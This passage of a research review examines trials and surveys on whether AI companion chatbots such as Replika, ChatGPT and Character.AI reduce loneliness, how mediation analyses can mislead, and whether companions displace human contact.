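Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, which anyone can download, unlike Sam, which existed only for research. They recruited 183 adults aged 18 to 72 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. The games were a good active control because both groups typed words into an app on their own, and both apps offered rewards and advertised subscriptions.

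The trial lasted 21 days. Participants did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. They completed the 20-item UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Among the 155 who finished, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure that includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging in one's community.

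The paper doesn't report how large the difference in loneliness was, only that it wasn't significant. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, the size of the drop within each session in the week-long experiment. The result is therefore good evidence against a large lasting benefit or harm, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

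The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game players 1.46, with a similar gap on day 14 and none on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so the higher scores could also mean that Replika left people feeling short of company. Both averages were low, since 2 on the scale meant "a little".

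Guingrich and Graziano also split the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31, who tended to be lonelier and have lower self-esteem, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater effect of Replika on their social lives than the others did, though these groups are small. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did report a greater effect.

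Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the view of companions as inherently addictive. But researchers had paid these participants to try Replika. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely may find it harder to stop.

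### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with a general-purpose assistant. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one of three modes with one of three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Some could talk about anything, while others received a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or on an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

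Loneliness, measured on an eight-item version of the UCLA scale, fell very slightly over the four weeks (β = −0.02). Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused the drop. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the changing season could have had the same effect.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between the groups. People who used the neutral voice (−0.04) or the engaging voice (−0.03) ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03). That last result counts somewhat against the idea that companion-like conversation is what helps, but the difference is too small for any individual user to notice.

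Another problem is that the researchers adjusted these figures for how many minutes a day people chatted, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore means comparing different sorts of people, which randomisation is supposed to prevent.

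In the trial's most worrying result, people who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end (0.03), even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how far to go beyond the required five minutes, so this result doesn't come from random assignment. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and started chatting more for that reason.

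An experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides a partial check on this result. If longer daily use causes loneliness, the heaviest users should benefit most from giving up AI. The effect of two weeks without AI assistants didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had previously used them (β = 0.002). It was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109), but this is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign account age. The check is partial because most participants used ChatGPT for work, and participants estimated their own daily minutes.

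### Warm and cold versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise evidence on whether an AI's companionable manner makes a lasting difference. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and controlled how much it tried to form a relationship with the user.

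A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, on pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding it to the numbers at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. They made five versions of the same model, ranging from formal to effusive, by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. Written instructions could also have set the tone, but users can override those by asking the model to behave differently.

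The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five versions, to emotional conversations or debates about government policy, and to an AI with or without a memory of earlier chats. They measured loneliness at the start and end with an eight-item UCLA scale but didn't report it separately. Because answers on loneliness, friendships, depression, anxiety and general well-being were closely related, the researchers combined them into an emotional health score and a social health score. Most of the loneliness items seem to have been included in the social health score, along with questions about friends and family, though some were included in the emotional health score.

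After four weeks, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on social health than those who had talked to the cold ones. The margin of error ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so a warm manner probably added no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Emotional health did not differ between the two groups. Memory made no difference to either score, although participants clearly noticed it. These results give little support to the idea that a more attentive companion relieves loneliness over time, but a combined score could hide a change in loneliness alone.

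Everyone in this trial also talked to an AI, so the comparison is between warm and cold conversation. Both might have helped, or neither. To estimate the effect of a month of conversations, Kirk and colleagues compared participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. Participants who had spent the month on emotional topics had about the same emotional health as that group, and those who had debated policy had slightly better emotional health. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so this comparison is much weaker than the ones within the trial.

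People felt 2.5 points out of 100 more positive right after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month. They also rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

Participants became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, especially with the warm versions, and talking to a warm version increased their intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a distinction from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people wanted the AI more over time while liking it less.

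That figure is lower than we would expect if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting increased in about 68% of participants and liking decreased in about 41%, so 28% would show both by chance. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed both trends.

### An app that sends its users to other people

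One longer trial did have a favourable result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or join a waiting list. The app includes a chatbot, Sunnie, that checks how students feel and suggests activities. Students had to use the app at least twice a week, and on average they used it about three and a half days a week.

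Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, and it fell slightly faster among students with the app (β = −0.03). The evidence is thin, since the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04) and was one of about a dozen outcomes. The waiting-list group also had no alternative activity, so the benefit might have come from taking part in something that felt supportive. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

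Flourish is also an unusual companion because it encourages students to pay someone a compliment, express gratitude or have a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these activities contributed to the fall in loneliness. If so, that would be cumulative relief of the second sort, in which a chat helps by changing what happens afterward. For example, a student who thanks a classmate may have someone to sit with later that week.

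### Why the longer trials look less encouraging

The five trials differ in almost every respect, including what they compared.

| Trial | Length | Groups compared | Loneliness measure | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's trial, as described by UBC | 2 weeks | Chatbot, student peer, one-sentence journal | UCLA scale, before and on day 15 | Fell only with a peer; chatbot no better than journal |
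| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika, word games | 20-item UCLA scale, four times | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Nine versions of ChatGPT use | 8-item UCLA scale, start and end | Tiny fall overall (−0.02), cause unknown; slightly lower with voice than text |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmer and colder versions of one AI | 8-item UCLA scale, combined with other measures | Social health 0.04 higher with warm AI, not significant |
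| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Well-being app, waiting list | Questionnaire at weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Fell slightly faster with the app (−0.03) |

Only two of the studies, Li's and the one by Guingrich and Graziano, compared a companion-style chatbot with an activity that didn't involve AI. Neither found a lasting benefit from the chatbot.

The most convincing explanation for why the longer trials disagree with the one-session experiments is the timing of the questions. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, just after a chat. In the longer trials, researchers asked how often people felt lonely, and in Li's trial they waited until the day after the final chat. Marta's scores would show a clear benefit by the first method and none by the second.

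A tougher comparison group explains the different results less well. Doing nothing for 15 minutes is easier to beat than a daily word game, but both teams also used journaling as a control. The chatbot built by De Freitas and colleagues beat journaling within a session, while Sam didn't over two weeks. The participants, the chatbots and the amount of writing also differed, so this isn't a clean test of timing, but it suggests that the choice of control group doesn't fully explain the results.

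Mood may also be easier to change than loneliness. Sam eased negative mood without making students less lonely. But when people gave up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell with no significant change in emotional state. A person who feels better after a chat hasn't necessarily become less lonely, and answers given straight afterwards may partly reflect a general good mood.

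Differences between the chatbots could also help explain the different results, since they ranged from a purpose-built friend to an assistant discussing history. Time spent chatting may matter too, because some of the long trials required only five or ten minutes a day, less than the 15 minutes in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Researchers didn't select participants for severe loneliness in either the one-session experiments or the longer trials. That can't explain why the results differ, but it limits what any of these studies can show about the people who most need help.

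Finally, the relief may be real but too brief for these trials to detect. In the week-long experiment, a chat lowered loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations. If that lasted for two of a person's 16 waking hours, the average effect over the day would be 0.025 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial with two groups would need about 25,000 people per group, or several thousand per group with a good adjustment for starting scores. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial that prompted people to rate their loneliness at random times of day, including long after a chat, which would show how quickly the relief fades.

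## Do belonging and self-esteem explain the effect?

People often feel less lonely straight after talking to a friendly chatbot, even if the relief is hard to find a day later. The Durham study offers an explanation, which goes in three steps:

1. Users perceive the companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive.
2. That perception strengthens their sense of belonging and their self-esteem.
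3. Stronger belonging and self-esteem make them less lonely.

Any of these steps could fail. Marta might find her companion attentive but feel no more accepted than before, or she might think better of herself and still be just as lonely. Bahar's team advise developers to build features that raise belonging and self-esteem, but if those feelings only accompany the drop in loneliness without causing it, such features may do little to make people less lonely.

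### Can a chatbot satisfy the need to belong?

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued that belonging is a need, not just a want, because people who lack it tend to become ill or disturbed as well as unhappy. They predicted that people with only frequent contact, or only a lasting bond of mutual concern, would be slightly better off than people with neither and worse off than people with both.

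An AI companion offers frequent contact without concern for the user, so the theory predicts that it will help somewhat, but less than a friend would. There is little evidence for this prediction. Baumeister and Leary found no rigorous studies of people who have frequent contact without an ongoing relationship, and relied partly on impressionistic accounts of prostitutes who tried to cultivate regular clients. They also thought that mutual care might be a preference rather than a need. If so, that would weaken Li's objection, reported by UBC, that chatbot users can't give anything back.

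More recent work suggests that people can feel accepted by things that cannot accept them. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, describe experiments in which thinking about a favourite television programme or being near an unfamiliar dog softened the effects of rejection. They conclude that many things can satisfy the motive to belong, at least temporarily.

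Software can threaten people's sense of belonging. In a computer game called Cyberball, participants toss a virtual ball with two other players, who soon stop throwing it to them. People feel rejected even though the game is meaningless and the players are strangers. In one version, even when the researchers told participants that a computer program was excluding them, participants reported a threat to their belonging and a lower mood.

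If the Cyberball program can make people feel excluded by not passing them a virtual ball, another program could plausibly make them feel included by asking about their day. But people may react more strongly to signs of rejection than to signs of acceptance, so Cyberball supports the Durham explanation only indirectly.

### Self-esteem as a gauge

Leary also proposed the theory behind the self-esteem pathway, called sociometer theory. In this theory, a person's self-esteem at any moment works as a gauge of relational value, meaning how much other people value having a relationship with them. If colleagues go to lunch without Marta, her self-esteem drops, and the drop is a warning that she may be losing their acceptance.

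According to Leary and Gabriel, people monitor whether others accept them, mostly without being aware of it, and even a momentary look of disinterest can get their attention. This may be why a chatbot's attention can raise someone's self-esteem even if she knows, when she thinks about it, that the program has no opinion of her.

The theory also creates a difficulty for the Durham account. If self-esteem only registers acceptance, raising it wouldn't make anyone less lonely unless they also felt more accepted. Feeling accepted would then both reduce loneliness and raise self-esteem, so the two pathways would really be one.

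Self-esteem could still have its own effect by changing what people do next. Leary and Gabriel suggest that changes in self-esteem may influence whom people try to befriend. After a week of encouraging conversations, Marta might sit down with colleagues she had assumed wouldn't want to be her friends. That would take longer than a single chat, and it could go badly if the companion had given her a false idea of how welcome she was.

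Experiments partly support the gauge theory. A 2010 meta-analysis by Blackhart and colleagues found that acceptance raised self-esteem compared with neutral treatment, but that rejection didn't reliably lower it. The finding on acceptance seems encouraging for companions, which mostly offer acceptance, but Leary and Gabriel point out that people usually perceive neutral feedback as rejection, so the neutral groups may already have felt somewhat rejected. An experiment that compares a warm chatbot with a curt one has the same problem, because the curt chatbot may lower self-esteem as much as the warm one raises it.

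### Is belonging different enough from loneliness?

If belonging is just the opposite of loneliness, then saying that AI companions reduce loneliness by increasing belonging restates the effect instead of explaining it. It is like saying that a heater makes a room less cold by making it warmer.

Lacking a sense of belonging differs from being lonely, since a contented recluse may have little sense of belonging and not be lonely. People with close relationships can also be lonely. Baumeister and Leary cite Robert Weiss's finding that housewives who had recently moved to the Boston area were often lonely despite strong marriages, because their husbands were out all day and they had no friends nearby.

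Questionnaires separate loneliness from belonging less well, because some items on the UCLA scale could equally measure belonging. In the version Guingrich and Graziano used, someone who says she never feels "shut out and excluded by others" is more or less saying that she belongs. In the ResponseSource release, belonging also includes feeling connected, which is very close to not feeling lonely. The word "belong" adds to the confusion. Leary and Gabriel concede that "need to belong" may have been a poor name, since people belong to clubs and teams but don't normally talk of belonging to a best friend.

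Researchers can reduce the overlap between measures of belonging and loneliness by removing the loneliness items that mention exclusion, then check whether the result holds. They can also test whether answers about belonging and loneliness form separate clusters. Self-esteem is easier to separate from loneliness, because a person with plenty of close friends can still dislike themselves.

### What a mediation analysis calculates

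Mediation analysis is the usual way to test an explanation of this kind. It estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable, the mediator:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the mediator changes with the supposed cause, and *b* is how much the outcome changes with the mediator when the supposed cause stays the same. Suppose people who talk to a companion score 5 points higher on belonging than people who don't (*a* = 5), and within each group, loneliness is 0.4 points lower for every extra point of belonging (*b* = −0.4). The indirect effect is 5 × −0.4, or −2 points. If the companion group is 3 points less lonely overall, 2 of those points count as the indirect effect through belonging, and the remaining point counts as the direct effect, which covers everything else.

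Multiplying *a* by *b* is sound, but the product can be interpreted causally only if *a* and *b* are both causal effects. The analysis can't test whether they are, and it will produce an indirect effect from any suitable set of correlations.

### How mood could produce the same result

Even if companions had no effect on belonging or loneliness, people's general mood could drive their answers to every question. Cheerful people would rate their companion as more attentive, feel that they belong and report little loneliness, while gloomy people would do the opposite. In a simple version of this scenario, each of the three answers correlates 0.7 with mood and is related to the other two only through mood.

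Any two of the answers will then correlate with each other, because both depend on mood. The correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A researcher who hasn't measured mood might treat attentiveness as the cause, belonging as the mediator and low loneliness as the outcome. With all scores in standard deviations, the analysis gives:

*a* = 0.49

*b* = (0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49 × 0.49) ≈ 0.33

*a* × *b* ≈ 0.16

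The researcher would report that attentiveness reduces loneliness partly by strengthening belonging, although neither link exists. With 350 participants, the margin of error would run from about 0.10 to 0.22, so the result would look quite secure. More participants would narrow the margin, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

Changing the order of the variables doesn't change the result either. Because all three correlations are equal, the researcher could put low loneliness first and attentiveness last and still get 0.16. The analysis would then seem to show that people who are less lonely feel that they belong, and that this leads them to see their companion as attentive.

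A weaker common cause would produce a smaller false indirect effect, only 0.05 if each answer correlated 0.5 with mood. Measuring mood and adjusting for it also helps, and in this example a perfect measure would reduce the indirect effect to zero. But mood is only one possible common cause, and researchers can't adjust for those they haven't measured.

A person's general view of relationships may be a more serious candidate. Baumeister and Leary cite work by Lakey and Cassady suggesting that people have fairly stable beliefs about how much support they get, and that these beliefs affect how they interpret and remember what others do. Some people feel unsupported even when those around them are supportive. The opposite tendency might lead someone to find a chatbot attentive, feel accepted by her neighbours and rarely feel lonely.

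There is some evidence that people bring such expectations to chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to the same generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How they perceived their own companion strongly predicted how they perceived the generic chatbot, and the two perceptions began to converge from the third week. How someone perceives a chatbot evidently depends a good deal on the person, so a correlation between finding a companion attentive and feeling less lonely may partly reflect what the user is like.

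Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 303 users and mapped a different pathway. A companion's psychological impact was most closely tied to its apparent ability to think and act, the feeling of a relationship with it, and engagement in conversation. Impact here meant things like attachment and the intensity of the bond, not loneliness, so the results don't contradict the Durham study. But they show that there are many possible mediators, and a survey that measures only belonging and self-esteem can't rule out the others.

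These limits apply to the method in general. The ResponseSource release gives no details of how Bahar's team tested their pathways, and they may have used experiments that address part of the problem.

### Three chatbots, one language model

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind on 16 May 2024. They randomly assigned people to talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. One was Jessie, the caring companion from their week-long experiment. Another was a general assistant that helped with any topic but kept its replies formal, concise and unemotional. The third, also used in their 713-person experiment, declined everything except simple tasks such as arithmetic. After excluding 98 people who failed a comprehension check, the researchers analysed data from 1,381.

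Participants rated their loneliness before and after the chat. Afterwards, they also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well it performed, such as by keeping track of context. All the scales ran to 100.

| Chatbot | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 492 | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
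| General assistant | 441 | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 448 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and it didn't fall with the limited chatbot. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the limited chatbot. All three used the same underlying model, so the difference must come from the instructions and small details of presentation. For example, the companion displayed "Jessie is writing", while the other two displayed "Processing your request, please wait".

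The differences in how much loneliness fell across the three groups match feeling heard more closely than performance. The assistant scored 13 points higher than the limited chatbot on feeling heard and reduced loneliness by 2.6 points more. The companion scored 46 points higher than the assistant and reduced loneliness by a further 6.6 points. Performance, by contrast, improved more between the limited chatbot and the assistant (18 points) than between the assistant and the companion (13 points).

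In their mediation analysis, De Freitas and colleagues attributed 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant to feeling heard, along with 7.9 points of its 9.2-point advantage over the limited chatbot. In the published paper, which reports this experiment as Study 4, they conclude that performance also explains some of the relief but that feeling heard matters more.

### Why random assignment isn't enough

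Random assignment establishes one part of this explanation. Chance decided who talked to Jessie, so the chatbots must have caused the large differences in feeling heard, and the companion must have caused the greater fall in loneliness.

However, participants were not randomly assigned to feel heard. The figure for *b* comes from comparing participants within each group who felt more heard with those who felt less heard. Among people who had talked to the same chatbot and rated its performance equally, each extra 10 points of feeling heard was associated with about 1.3 points more relief from loneliness. Those who felt more heard may have been in a better mood, more talkative or more inclined to like chatbots, and any of these could also have made them feel less lonely.

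Both ratings came from the same survey after the chat, which makes the problem worse. A participant who enjoyed the conversation for any reason might give favourable answers to all the questions. If half of the association within the groups came from such general goodwill, feeling heard could explain about 3 points of the companion's advantage over the assistant instead of about 6.

Unlike the other chatbots, the companion also had a human name, and it was probably more fun to talk to. An experiment can show that a companion with all these features reduces loneliness without showing which feature is responsible. The comparisons with journaling and YouTube by De Freitas and colleagues suggest only that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the effect.

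The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change how attentive people find it. Feeling heard is close to synthetic mindfulness, and it overlaps with loneliness less than belonging does, because the questions used to measure it are about the chatbot, not the person's social life. But the researchers didn't measure belonging or self-esteem, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the Durham explanation that involves them.

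### Seeing a mind in the machine

In their three-week trial of Replika, Guingrich and Graziano tested another mediator, anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. They asked participants, for example, whether the chatbot could feel pain or love and whether it was conscious. They expected people who wanted company to anthropomorphize Replika more, and Replika to influence their dealings with other people more as a result.

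The results from the 78 Replika users fitted this account. People with a greater desire to connect at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more (*a* = 0.54), and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater effect on their social lives (*b* = 0.30). The indirect effect was 0.54 × 0.30, or 0.16, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.33. Loneliness at the start didn't predict anthropomorphism, so the desire to connect seems to matter more here than loneliness.

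The outcome in this analysis was how much people thought the chatbot had affected their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, for better or worse. Loneliness was a separate measure, and it didn't differ between the Replika and word-game groups. People who saw Replika as humanlike tended to think it had helped their relationships, but Guingrich and Graziano found that these people didn't score any higher for social health, the measure that includes belonging.

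The word-game players provide a useful check on *b*. The more they attributed mental qualities to games such as Wordle, the more they reported that the games had affected their social lives. The coefficient was 0.31, almost exactly the same as for Replika. It is hard to believe that seeing a mind in a word game changes anyone's friendships. A likelier explanation is that some people give higher ratings to most things, or readily believe that whatever they are doing affects them. The same tendency could account for much of the link among Replika users. A study of belonging would benefit from a similar comparison, to check whether belonging appears to mediate the effect equally well for an activity that offers no company.

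### An experiment on belonging itself

To find out whether belonging reduces loneliness, researchers would have to change people's sense of belonging directly, not just measure it. Psychologists have already done this in experiments that Leary and Gabriel describe, where participants learned that others in the study had voted them out of a group or chosen them last for a team. Researchers could use the same method to make people feel accepted.

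Participants would first write a short introduction about themselves. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half that other participants had read their introductions and picked them first for a discussion group. They would tell the other half that a computer had drawn the groups by lot, which should feel less like a rejection than hearing nothing. Within each half, the researchers would then randomly assign people either to talk to a companion for 15 minutes or to play word games. Everyone would rate their belonging at the end of the session, and their loneliness then and again the next day on a scale without items about being left out. Afterwards, the researchers would have to explain the deception to the participants they had misled.

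If belonging reduces loneliness, the people the group supposedly picked should be less lonely than the rest, even if they only played word games. This comparison would test *b* without relying on a correlation between two sets of answers.

The experiment could also test whether companions work by increasing belonging. Baumeister and Leary expect the need to belong to show satiation, meaning that people who already have enough acceptance gain less from more of it. They cite experiments in which praise normally improved children's performance on a task, but not if the children had just received plenty of it in an interview. A companion that works through belonging should likewise help people less if they have just learned that a group wants them. If it helps both halves of the participants equally, it probably works in some other way.

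Researchers would need to interpret a smaller benefit carefully, because people who are already less lonely have less room to improve. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would also need about 800 people if acceptance completely removed a companion effect of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 3,100 if it only halved the effect.

Being picked by a group would probably also raise self-esteem, as the gauge theory predicts, so this design couldn't separate the two Durham pathways. The researchers could separate them by adding participants who privately receive a high score on a puzzle, which should raise their self-esteem. If self-esteem reduces loneliness by itself, these people should also feel less lonely. If it is only a gauge, their loneliness should stay about the same.

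## Do AI companions take the place of human contact?

Displacement happens when time or exchanges with an AI system replace time or exchanges with people. If Marta spends an hour with her AI companion instead of phoning her mother in Porto, she and her mother both lose some human contact. She loses none if she would otherwise have watched videos. Folk's "social junk food" argument depends on displacement.

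A companion might instead lead to more human contact by giving people confidence or practice. Marta might rehearse asking a colleague to lunch, find it sounds less awkward than she feared, and then ask the colleague.

### What each idea predicts

Both ideas are older than AI companions. Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, tested them on teenagers' internet use. Under the displacement hypothesis, online communication takes time away from existing friends, which weakens the friendships and lowers well-being. Under the stimulation hypothesis, it leads to more time with those friends and better friendships. Stimulation is easy to imagine when teenagers message each other, because they can arrange to meet. Users can't meet an AI companion in person, so it would have to increase human contact indirectly.

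*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* considers whether a companion can be a "secure base", meaning a source of support that makes it easier to go out and deal with the rest of life. In a survey of teenagers it cites, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. But the evidence that companions can be a secure base is tentative, and the paper calls for rigorous research on whether they replace human contact.

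Displacement could also work in more than one way. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI romantic partners, suggests that a companion may compete with a human partner for attention and emotional investment. It may also make the compromise and mutual care of human relationships feel less worthwhile, because the AI relationship centres on the user's own needs. The first effect would probably end sooner than the second. Marta would get her evenings back on the day she deleted the app, but if she had become used to a relationship centred on her own needs, other people might still seem like hard work for some time.

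A third possibility is that companions mainly replace other uses of a screen.

| What the companion mainly does | Human contact as use increases | Human contact when use stops |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces time with people | Falls | Rises, perhaps slowly |
| Gives confidence or practice | Rises | Falls, or stays up if the user has learned something |
| Replaces other screen time | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

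The third row seems to describe social media best. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) found very little direct or causal evidence that social media displaces face-to-face time, and concluded that it most likely displaces other media. Face-to-face time did fall, but the decline in the United States, Great Britain and Australia began well before social media and continued steadily, according to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022).

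If that decline is continuing, companion users will tend to see a little less of other people each year even if companions have no effect, so a study needs a comparison group. The precedent may also be too reassuring, because a companion is a much closer substitute for conversation than scrolling through photographs is.

### Rehearsal and withdrawal

Yuan and colleagues heard about both outcomes in their interviews. One person, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, found a fictional character who resembled the friend and tried out what they wanted to say, which helped them organize their thoughts. Another no longer saw the need for a circle of friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." This person had tried to put human contact first but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

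A third interviewee said their chatbot had suggested finding more people to talk to, "but then there was no one with me". Practice and encouragement from a chatbot help only if there are other people to talk to.

Stigma may also lead users to lose human contact. One user interviewed said that most people they had told about AI chatbots reacted negatively, and another's family and friends complained about how much that user chatted. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users may respond by reaching out to others less. In that case, a companion could reduce someone's human contact even if it took up very little time.

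These accounts show that some users believe a companion has changed their social lives, for better or worse, but not whether the person who stopped seeing friends would have done so without the companion.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, from September 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI companions displace human contact among their users. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how readily they disclosed personal things to them. In the second survey, they also asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week, with six possible answers from "less than 10 minutes" to "more than 3 hours".

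At follow-up, people who were more engaged with the chatbots spent less time with other people. The association was −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.15 for self-disclosure and −0.14 for companionship, which the researchers identified from people's own descriptions of the relationship. People who spent more time with others, in turn, had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two links gives the indirect effect:

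−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

So someone who used AI companions one standard deviation more intensively than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced human contact. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles.

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that lower in-person interaction explains less than half of the link between engagement and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. More intensive use at follow-up was associated with well-being that was 0.08 lower, or 0.06 lower once the researchers added in-person time to the model. In-person time therefore accounts for about 30% of the association, and the share is similar for companionship and self-disclosure. The remaining 0.06 was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

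Timing is a bigger problem, because engagement, in-person time and well-being in this chain all come from the follow-up survey. The researchers didn't ask about in-person time at the start, so they can't tell whether it fell for anyone. Suppose Marta breaks her ankle and is stuck at home for weeks. She sees few people, talks to her AI companion for hours and feels low. If she takes the survey during that time, her answers will fit the displacement account, even though her injury reduced her contact with people before she started chatting more.

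The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start when they predicted well-being at the end, but not when they predicted in-person time. People who were already unhappy may have both avoided company and used chatbots more.

Engagement at the start of the year would be better evidence, because it came first. It had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03 or −0.04) once the researchers accounted for engagement at follow-up. They did find small indirect associations (−0.02 to −0.03), because people who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later. But these also depend on a link between engagement and well-being measured in the same follow-up survey.

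Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by blending people's answers from the two surveys to simulate their chatbot use at points in between. The association with lower well-being persisted, but it weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This could mean that chatbots have short-lived effects, or that people's current circumstances influence both their chatbot use and their well-being. The simulation can't establish the order of chatbot use and human contact, because the study measured contact only once.

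Almost 63% of the original participants didn't take part in the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully account for unmeasured differences. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and leaving them out made little difference to the pattern.

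Among the 331 people who carried on, 173 described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship later (0.32), even after accounting for their initial use for companionship. Someone who joins for entertainment may therefore end up with a companion that could compete with friends, so sorting people by their original motive would miss some of these users.

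Zhang and colleagues point out that if users turn their attention from friends and family to a chatbot, those friends and family lose company too. A study that measures only users' loneliness would leave out Marta's mother, who now gets one call a week instead of three.

### Giving people a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from something else, such as a broken ankle. They asked participants whether Replika or the games had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, and the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Replika users also wanted company slightly more than the word-game players did at first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a companion quickly satisfied people's desire for company.

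That is some evidence against rapid displacement, although ten minutes a day takes little time away from other people. Participants also reported only how they felt about their social lives, not how many hours they spent with others.

Guingrich and Graziano describe two other trials whose results differ. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people encouraged to talk to a chatbot about personal matters came to like spending time with other people more. In a four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less over time. Both changes would be expected if the chatbot met some of their need for company and so gave them less reason to see friends. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the cause is unknown.

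### Chatbots that students imagined

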